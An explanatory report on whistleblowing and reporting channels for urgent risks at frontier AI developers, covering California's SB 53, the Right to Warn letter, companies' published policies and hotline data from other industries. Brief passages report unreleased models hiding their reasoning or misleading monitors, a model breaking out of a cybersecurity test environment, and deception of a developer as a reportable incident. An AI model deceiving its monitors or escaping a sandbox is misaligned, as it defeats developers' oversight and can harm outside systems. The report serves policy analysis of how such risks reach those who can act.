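# Internal and external reporting channels for urgent AI risks

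## What reporting channels are and when an AI risk is urgent

A reporting channel is a way for a worker to report danger or wrongdoing at work to someone who can act on it. In a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the danger may be a model that could help people build weapons, or an intruder who is copying an unreleased system. A worker who notices the danger can go to a superior, a government office, an outside body with expertise, or the press. These channels differ in speed, in risk to the worker, and in what the recipient can do.

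An internal channel is any route to someone within the company, from a manager or hotline to the board. An external channel leads outside the company, to an authority (a government body that receives reports, such as a regulator, an attorney general or the EU AI Office), an independent body, or the public. Giving information to the press or directly to the public is called public disclosure. Retaliation means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming someone because they reported, and a protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Policy designers disagree about the order in which workers should use these channels. Under an internal-first rule, the law protects or rewards an external report only if the worker reported internally first, with exceptions. A free-choice rule protects workers equally whether they report first to the company or to an authority.

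The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. Statutes set their own thresholds for which companies they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

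### What each recipient can do

A report reduces a danger only if the recipient can do something with it, and no recipient can do everything.

| Recipient | Learn | Verify | Stop | Punish | Warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Holds the model, the logs and the staff who know them | Can rerun a test or inspect a server at once | Can delay a launch or shut down a system the same day | Can discipline staff, hardly itself | Can alert users and other developers, at a cost to itself |
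| Authority | Depends on what developers and workers send | Needs expert staff and access | Often lacks a clear power over a release | Can fine or sue where someone broke the law | Can pass reports to other parts of government |
| Independent body | Depends on the developer's consent or on a worker | Strong where the developer grants access | No power | No power | Only as far as its contracts allow |
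| Public | Depends on leaks and published documents | Weak | No power, only pressure | Lost trust, customers or investors | Reaches everyone, including people who would misuse the details |

The company can act fastest on what its employees know. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company might hold models back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. But the executives who can order a delay are also responsible for its cost, and researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

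Authorities can investigate and punish, but in the United States they have little power to stop an AI release. LawAI points out that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers, lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million for violating SB 53. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make government reviews of new models compulsory.

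Governments also have difficulty verifying reports. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey of frontier developers' employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. The paper does not give the number of respondents, and Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, so the result is arguably better evidence that this lack of confidence exists than of how widespread it is.

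An independent body may be an adviser to workers or an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practice. Evaluators can check a great deal when a developer gives them access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But SB 53 does not protect evaluators, and Ganz and Koch note that a non-disclosure agreement can forbid them to take a concern to a regulator or even to the developer's own board.

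Public disclosure reaches the most people, but they have the least power to intervene directly. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, when Mills's article appeared on 24 November 2026, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear from the employees themselves, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. Legislators can hold hearings and pass laws, but both take longer than a product launch. Readers also cannot check what anonymous sources have told a reporter.

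### A worker's report and a developer's incident report

Developers must also report some incidents to governments, and these reports are easy to confuse with a worker's. Under the California statute, as published by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file incident reports, but the Office is only required to review those from developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which binds the companies that sign it, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

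The two kinds of report have different triggers. LawAI sets out the four events that count as critical safety incidents in California:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or removal, with death, injury or damage to or loss of property as a result;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
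4. a model's use of deception against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case does not require harm. Ganz and Koch therefore argue that the law leaves it to employees to give specific warnings before an incident. This is slightly overstated, because the deception case is an exception and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. But they are right about most dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. For example, a developer that discovers a flaw in a safety test has no incident to report.

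A worker's report can concern a danger, a breach of the law or, in some jurisdictions, either. It is also a check on the developer's own reports, since an employee who believes the company has concealed an incident can tell an authority. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends incident reporting as a way for governments to gather evidence of harm after release, and separately recommends whistleblower protection for the exceptional case in which information leaves a company that did not choose to disclose it.

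### Why insiders often know first

Developers use their newest models internally before they sell them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Delaney and colleagues record that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available to the company's staff from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. During such a period, staff see the test results, while outsiders may not know that the model exists. Some models never reach the market, so they never receive the scrutiny that comes with a launch. SB 53 and the EU Code both require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues observe that neither specifies what information developers should disclose about it.

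Security lapses are also hard to see from outside. Bommasani and colleagues list precautions against the theft of model weights, such as access controls and insider threat detection. Outsiders could not tell in 2025 whether leading developers had these in place. Launch decisions are even harder to see. A company may release a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, and the only people who know may be those who attended the meeting where it was decided. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that such a release can pose a clear risk without breaking any existing law.

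In the article by Mills, more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. No outsider could have reported this. But some of the sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Insiders learn the facts earlier, but any one of them can still be wrong about the danger. For example, a researcher who knows one test thoroughly may know little about the safeguards that another team has built.

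### The Right to Warn letter

Who should hear such concerns became a prominent question in AI in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). On 4 June 2024, he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). By TIME's count, eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

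Its argument rested on the information advantage. AI companies, the signatories wrote, possess "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, with only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Staff could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

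1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those recipients and with the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
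4. not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

With the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, workers should use it before going to the public. This is weaker than a rule that workers must report internally first, because the process would also include regulators and an independent body, so workers would only have to delay public disclosure.

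Companies have made partial progress. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic was preparing to publish one in December 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The letter set no deadlines. If a worker may go to the public only "after other processes have failed", some dangers do not leave enough time for those processes to fail first.

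### Urgency and the time available

A channel is fast enough if its response time is shorter than the time available. The time available is the time left before the harm happens or can no longer be undone. The response time runs from a report to an action that reduces the danger; acknowledging the report is not enough. A risk is urgent when the time available is so short that the ordinary routes may not produce such an action within it. Urgency differs from severity, since a grave danger that is years away leaves time for almost any route.

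The first case is a model about to be released. There are usually days or weeks to act on a warning, and the company can gain time by delaying the launch. After release, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If the developer has published the weights, everyone who downloaded them still has them. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw the breach would have needed to report it before the test began. Sayidali and colleagues imagine such an employee telling a government body, and they find it unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

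An ongoing theft of model weights may leave hours or less to respond. Once a copy is out, the developer has lost control of it and the thief can remove its safety training, as Delaney and colleagues explain. In practice, only the company's own security staff can prevent this, by cutting the connection. A report to an authority may still help to catch the thief or warn potential victims. An employee who notices a security lapse weeks before anyone exploits it has more time to report it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill still pending in November 2026, would protect reports of such lapses, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

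Safety practice can also erode over months. A developer allows slightly less time for testing before each release, lets monitoring alerts pile up unread, and moves reviewers to other work. Perhaps no single step breaks a law or even a company policy. A worker has time to use almost any channel, but nobody knows when that time will run out, and there is always a reason to wait another month. Outsiders struggle to see the trend. Delaney and colleagues compare the three weeks METR had with GPT-5 before its release to GPT-4's six months of internal use, and take the difference as a sign that the period before launch has shortened. But the first figure measures an outside evaluator's access and the second measures internal use, and OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 internally for longer than three weeks. An employee who had worked on both models could say whether testing became less thorough.

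### An invented example: ten days before release

A researcher at a large frontier developer works on dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could substantially help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. Ten days before a new model's planned release, she discovers that her team ran one of these tests wrongly. They should have tested a version of the model without its trained refusals, to see what it is able to do. Instead, they tested the finished product, which declined most of the questions, and recorded the refusals as a lack of ability. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from the low score in the release file about how much the model could help a person who found a way around the refusals.

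She tells her manager, who wants to ship on the planned date and repeat the test afterwards. His position is defensible, since the previous model passed a correct version of the test, the product has other safeguards, and most faulty tests don't hide a serious problem. She cannot show that the model is dangerous, but she can show that the company does not know whether it is, and that the people approving the launch think the company does know.

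Her warning so far is duty speech, meaning a warning given as part of the job, and she may not think of herself as a whistleblower. Nobody has suffered harm, so the developer does not have to file an incident report with California. She could go to someone above her manager, write to the attorney general, consult an outside expert or call a journalist. Whether the law would protect her depends on details of her role and of the risk. If the company's published safety framework promises a valid test of this kind before every release, shipping on the faulty result would break that promise. Under SB 53, a large developer's failure to follow its framework is a violation that any employee may report.

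## Reporting inside an AI company

The researcher with the faulty test has already used an internal channel by telling her manager. A large developer usually offers several more: a safety lead, an anonymous hotline, legal or compliance staff who look into reports, and a committee of the board. She can go to any of these without trying the others first. For each channel, she needs to know who would decide what to do about her report, what that person could stop, and what they could lose if she is right.

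### From the manager to the board

Suppose her company has rules like OpenAI's, which are the most detailed that any frontier developer has published. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026), staff should normally raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion during research, product development and launches. Her manager can have the test rerun and ask colleagues to remove the old score from the release file, but he probably cannot postpone the launch alone. OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns up promptly, but this one has reasons not to, because he would have to both admit his team's mistake and ask for a delay.

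The safety lead is the person or group responsible for the company's safety framework. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan held the post in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI workers with concerns and campaigns for stronger protection.

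Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a safety lead can stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers. Most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a similar role without describing it. These scores measure only what companies have written down, and a safety lead may have more influence in practice.

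According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a panel of reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped written commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. If a company no longer promises to pause, a worker who reports that it failed to do so cannot cite a broken commitment. A safety lead may also have a conflict of interest if they approved the test that a researcher now calls faulty.

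A hotline lets workers report a concern without giving their names. OpenAI's Integrity Line takes spoken and written reports, and compliance staff can exchange messages with the reporter without learning who she is. Anthropic uses a platform from an outside vendor, NAVEX. Hotline staff cannot stop a launch, so they pass reports to people inside the company, who are the compliance team at OpenAI and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. In a small team, a report may also reveal who wrote it if it includes details that only a handful of people knew, such as which version of the model a test used.

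OpenAI's compliance team handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. *Misconduct* covers breaches of law or company policy and workplace health and safety risks. A misconduct report leads to an investigation, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An *AI safety concern* is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Compliance staff and subject-matter experts review these concerns with no deadline, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can close the matter if so, or otherwise take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board.

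The researcher's case could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. An honest mistake in a test is a safety concern, and OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI counts an *intentional* violation of its policies on safe development as misconduct. If her manager knows that the test was invalid and the framework requires a valid one, she could arguably report misconduct and expect an answer within two business days. This argument would be worth including in her report to the company.

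Compliance staff can escalate a concern but cannot block a release, and they work for the company. The conflict of interest was greater under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which sent workers to their manager, human resources, the legal department or the hotline. Transformer objected that reports went through the same lawyers who would have to respond on the company's behalf. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomes the compliance team's larger role but says it is unclear how independent the team is from lawyers, human resources and executives. AIWI also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, which warns that company lawyers must "act in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower".

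Within the company, only the board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, but the compliance team decides whether a concern reaches it. AIWI found no published way for a worker who disagrees with the outcome to approach the committee directly. OpenAI described a more open system in a survey of AI companies, Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), where it listed board members among the people staff could report to. Directors also have a conflict of interest because they are responsible for the company's commercial success, and they get most of their information from the executives whose decision is in question.

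### Which companies publish their policies

AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's open letter, rates how much a company reveals, not how good its system is:

- Level 0: the company says that it has a policy, forbids retaliation in general terms and gives a contact address.
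- Level 1: it publishes the policy, including who may report what, how investigations run, their deadlines, any appeal, guarantees of independence and the right to go to an authority.
- Level 2: it publishes results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied the reporters were.

In December 2025 Anthropic became the second developer, after OpenAI, to publish a policy, but it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic has not published its policies on other misconduct. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's new policy in January 2026. No company in the campaign's ratings had reached Level 2, although Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and have it reviewed internally and externally. Publishing results is more common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies,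 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name it.

AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compares the publicly disclosed reporting channels of seven frontier developers on scope, protection against retaliation and independence of review, and finds wide variation on all three. AIWI wants companies to strengthen these protections, so it has an interest in drawing attention to gaps. A review of public documents can also miss protections that a company describes only to its staff.

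The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies about whistleblowing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered. Meta did not, so its row in the table below relies on the institute's scores and its *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), which describes Meta's code of conduct. Where a cell begins with "says", the only evidence is the company's own answer.

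| Company | Public text | Concerns it covers | Anonymity | Who looks into a report | Deadlines | Going outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Law, company policy and any good-faith AI safety concern | Hotline with two-way contact | Compliance team with subject-matter experts | Misconduct: 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days to update; safety concerns: none | Any authority, without telling the company |
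| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches only | RSP breaches; says other policies cover law and wider safety concerns | Outside vendor's platform | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report concerns that officer | No credit from the institute in 2025 | Says it protects outside reports broadly |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Says law, safety framework and wider safety concerns | Says yes, with technical safeguards | Says an independent function | Says 7 days to acknowledge, 30 to update, 90 to finish | Says it protects outside reports broadly |
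| Meta | Code of conduct | Nothing specific to AI safety | Hotline | In-house process under the code | No credit from the institute in 2025 | Some information on outside channels |
| xAI | None | Says breaches of law only | Says yes, without specific technical safeguards | Says an independent function | Says none | Says it protects reports to a regulator |

Neither the institute's scores nor the campaign's ratings include Microsoft, so outsiders have no comparable assessment of its channels.

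All four companies that answered said that their investigators could open a case against senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scores policies out of ten, nevertheless gave OpenAI and Google only 6 for having a provably impartial recipient, Anthropic 4 and xAI 2. Overall, Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The highest score for how companies investigate was Google's 3. For governance and quality assurance of the reporting system, Meta got 1 and the others got zero. All eight companies in the comparison, including three Chinese ones, scored zero for a right to appeal and for written confirmation within seven days. These scores predate OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies. OpenAI has since added a two-day target for misconduct reports, but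 AIWI could still find no right to appeal.

Some of the survey answers seem to overstate the protection that companies offer. OpenAI said that it fully protected disclosures to outside parties, a category in which the institute had included accredited journalists, and it received 10 out of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media. Yet its attached note mentioned only law enforcement and regulatory agencies, and its 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct, although an appendix for the EU notes that the law there protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. Google said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, but the institute gave it zero on that point, perhaps because no public document contains the promise. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system in the bottom three. A worker at Google DeepMind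 should therefore check the deadlines in the internal policy before relying on them.

### What California requires inside the company

California's *SB 53*, in effect since the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an internal process for anonymous reports. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. These "covered employees" are the staff responsible for critical safety risks, and the researcher would probably qualify. Her colleagues on short-term contracts would not, because the legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in late amendments.

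According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, the developer must also update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, it must send a summary of reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report implicates. This exception is meant to address the conflict of interest at the top of the company, but it works only if whoever prepares the summary recognises that an executive is implicated, and that person may well work for the executive.

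In AIWI's view, OpenAI's policy meets the core of these requirements because it allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation. But it doesn't explicitly promise monthly updates, quarterly briefings or a separate procedure for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but a worker can't tell from the policy alone.

If the researcher reports ten days before the launch, her first monthly update is due about twenty days after it, and the directors may wait up to three months for a summary. These deadlines are maximums, so a conscientious company can answer her the same day. But a company can also comply with both duties and still release the model on the basis of the faulty test, because neither duty requires it to reach a decision before the launch. A deadline tied to the planned launch date would suit her case better than one counted from the date of her report.

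Monthly updates work better when safety practices erode slowly. A worker who reports that the company has been shortening its tests can see each month whether anything has changed. If two or three updates contain only assurances, she has a written record to show an authority.

### The case for telling the company

Developers have good reasons to want concerns raised internally. The company controls the launch, so an internal report can reach the decision-maker within an hour. An outside recipient has to understand the problem, then find someone with the power to act, and usually contacts the company anyway. If a researcher wants a test rerun rather than a fine or a new law, only her employer can do that immediately.

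Another reason to raise concerns internally first is that colleagues often have the technical context to assess them. OpenAI argues that evaluating and resolving safety concerns "can be a high context endeavor", so it prefers to start with ordinary discussion. A colleague might know that another team tested the right version of the model last week, or that a filter blocks the dangerous questions regardless of how the model would answer them. An outsider would need days to establish this, as well as access to logs, model versions and people that only the company can give. Many concerns will turn out to have an innocent explanation, which a meeting can quickly uncover. If staff took every concern to a regulator first, the regulator would have less time for the serious ones, and staff might become reluctant to voice half-formed doubts in front of colleagues.

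Internal reporting also keeps sensitive information inside the company. The questions in a biological weapons test may themselves be hazardous, and a precise description of a security flaw is useful to a thief. Companies also worry about their trade secrets, and Transformer acknowledges that executives have reason to fear that a company would become unmanageable if staff released them and called it whistleblowing.

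In most of the AI and technology cases that AIWI has collected, workers first raised their concern internally and went outside only after the company had failed to resolve it. This partly supports the developers, since it suggests that workers see the same advantages in reporting internally. It also shows that internal reporting had failed in many of the known cases, though a collection of whistleblower stories will miss concerns that a manager quietly resolved.

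### When the recipient chose the risk

All these advantages depend on a recipient who wants to know about the problem. An internal report works well when decision-makers are unaware of the problem, but much less well if they already know and have decided to accept the risk. AIWI therefore advises insiders to consider, before reporting, how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the issue and whether the report fits the leadership's commercial goals.

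The researcher is in the better position because the people approving the launch believe the test was valid, so they will learn something new if her report gets past her manager. Suppose instead that the head of the product division had learned of the error a week earlier and decided to ship anyway. The question in OpenAI's review is whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information. If he is the right person, the answer is yes, and the compliance team could close the matter within its own rules. Her report would have changed nothing, and the executive might now know who objected.

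OpenAI could fairly reply that a company cannot function if every overruled employee may reopen a decision. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was made in good faith and after real debate. This test works best for ordinary business risks, where the company bears most of the loss if it is wrong. When other people would bear the loss, approval by the right executive is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

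The other arguments for the internal route are also weaker in this situation. The person with the most context may be the one who made the decision in question, and can always answer that the critic has not seen the whole picture. Secrecy is a strong reason not to go to the press, but a weaker one not to tell an authority that can keep a report confidential. OpenAI lets its staff report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those that a legal department runs. AIWI's more moderate advice is to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, which is sensible but uses up part of the ten days.

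### Reporting to the board or to internal audit

One way to keep the benefits of an internal report is to bypass the executives. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend a channel independent of both executive management and the legal team. Ideally, the board would govern it and workers could use it to report directly to the board. Ganz and Koch also want the law to explicitly protect duty speech (reports made as part of one's job), since an employer can otherwise argue that a safety researcher who reported a bad test was only doing her job.

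A direct line would let the researcher reach someone who can overrule the head of product, without first needing the compliance team to agree with her. But a director who reads that a test measured refusals instead of ability needs someone to explain why this matters, and the nearest experts work for the executives. In the survey, OpenAI said that its investigators could consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, and Google DeepMind said that it also had AI experts within the whistleblowing function and a budget to hire outside ones without management's approval. A board could solve part of this problem with the same arrangements. It would also need a director who reads reports between meetings, because the researcher can't wait three weeks for the next committee meeting.

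An internal audit team gives the board its own permanent staff to check whether the company's risk management works. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes the team as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. He draws on the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. The first line builds the products and bears the main responsibility for their risks, the second gives expert support and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit, which takes no part in the core operations. According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance.

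He proposes that the audit team could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. This would suit the researcher, because an auditor could ask for the test logs, confirm which version of the model the team had used, and tell the board that the score in the release file was invalid. The auditor would not have built the model or promised a launch date. The auditor would only have to decide whether the company had done the test it claimed to have done, which takes far less expertise than deciding whether the model is safe.

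Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. It is unclear how far this carries over to AI, where auditors have fewer settled standards to check against. Auditors also miss things that workers know. Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries showing that whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. This is a reason for an audit team to take reports as well as carry out its own inspections.

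Few developers seem to have followed the advice. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored 0% on involving internal audit. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. Capture is the most serious limit here, because a chief executive who influences the auditors' budget and careers brings back the conflict of interest that internal audit was meant to remove. For a launch ten days away, the head of audit would also need the right to call the committee's chair at once, since an ordinary audit plan takes longer than that.

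## How well internal channels work in companies and hospitals

Frontier developers do not publish how many concerns their staff raise internally or what comes of them, so evidence on whether internal channels work has to come from other employers. Listed companies in the United States provide the most data, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required them to set up internal systems for reporting accounting problems. Hospitals provide less data but are a closer parallel, because a doctor who thinks too many of a colleague's patients are dying has to make a technical case to people who may not want to hear it, and patients bear the risk if nobody listens.

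### Two million hotline reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to the hotlines of over 1,000 listed US companies. They asked whether companies that receive many reports later have more legal trouble or less. Such companies could have more because they have more misconduct to report, or less if managers use the reports to fix problems before anyone sues.

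The data came from NAVEX, the largest vendor of such systems and the one whose platform Anthropic uses. Stubben and Welch could see what type of problem a report concerned, whether the reporter gave a name and how the case ended, but not the text of the report. They measured how actively a company used its system by the number of reports per employee, how often managers opened each case file, and how much of the form reporters filled in. According to NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a white paper on an early version of the study, reports rose from 5.83 to 15.74 per thousand employees between 2004 and 2016. Computer companies, probably the group in the data most similar to AI developers, received 5.55 per thousand, compared with 26.01 in utilities.

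Companies that used their hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch gave the size of the link in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post based on the 2018 version of their paper, which covered over 900 companies. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher than another's had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. In the 2020 paper, companies with more reports also had fewer and smaller government fines. The link with the number of lawsuits is modest, at about 93 lawsuits over three years for the more active company for every 100 at the less active one.

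This link may not be causal. A well-run company may both invite reports and break fewer laws, in which case the hotline itself contributes little. The study's own results make this plausible. Internal Auditor quotes a passage from it reporting that companies with weaker governance, weaker internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings use their hotlines less. Any of these traits could lead to lawsuits on its own.

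To address this problem, Stubben and Welch compared hotline use in one year with lawsuits in later years, so that the lawsuits could not simply have prompted the reports. They also controlled for other things that affect a company's risk of being sued, such as its size. They found no link between hotline use and complaints to regulators, although one would expect a link if many reports merely meant many problems. But these checks cannot fully separate the effect of the hotline from the effect of honest managers. Managers' honesty is hard to measure, and a company that has honest managers one year will probably still have them three years later. To settle the question, researchers would need companies to improve their hotlines for reasons unrelated to how well they were managed, for example because they had been chosen at random.

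NAVEX sells the systems, so it has an interest in a stronger conclusion. In its white paper, it tells compliance officers that "More internal reporting activity is always better" and claims that companies with busy hotlines had fewer complaints to a federal regulator. The researchers reported no association in either direction in their own post. The lawsuit figures come from the researchers and deserve more weight than the advice NAVEX based on them.

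A busy hotline at least shows that staff can get through, which they can't at some companies. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, sent four different inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies. One fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, and about 10% did not respond promptly. He also mentions Wells Fargo, where officers did nothing after numerous hotline inquiries about staff creating fraudulent customer accounts. A worker who may one day need a hotline urgently could test it beforehand with a harmless question.

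### Closing times, substantiation and anonymity

The newest figures are in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation took 28 days to close a typical case, up from 21 the year before. Only 11% of organisations typically closed cases in under ten days, about half as many as in 2024. NAVEX suggests that heavier caseloads, staff cuts and more complex cases may have caused the slowdown, but its data cannot show which did.

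In NAVEX's data, the median organisation substantiated 44% of reports, meaning that investigators found them at least partly correct. The rate was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. This gap does not show that anonymous reporters are less truthful, because they may have less evidence or may not answer investigators' questions. Only 31% of them returned to the system after filing. NAVEX also excludes cases that ended for lack of information, which may be more common when the reporter is anonymous, so the real gap could be wider. Anonymous cases took only a few days longer to close. More than half of reports are anonymous, both at the median organisation in NAVEX's data and in the figures of a second vendor, Safecall (2026).

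Reports about danger differ from the average report. The table shows some of the report types closest to the concerns an AI worker might have, along with retaliation complaints.

| Type of report | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated | Median days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to a person, animals or property | 0.43% | 7% | 83% | 16 |
| Health and safety | 6.60% | 30% | 64% | 23 |
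| Product quality and safety | 0.69% | 18% | 69% | 36 |
| Confidential and proprietary information | 0.59% | 21% | 73% | 31 |
| Retaliation | 1.20% | 31% | 16% | 35 |

Roughly 10,000 reports concerned an imminent threat. Most of these reporters gave their names, and investigators usually found that they were right. These cases took a median of 16 days to close, but NAVEX does not measure how long the danger lasted. A company may remove the danger on the first day and finish the paperwork two weeks later. Some organisations also mark a case as closed on the day they pass it to another department, which may then spend weeks on it. NAVEX warns that internal reporting systems "are not emergency services".

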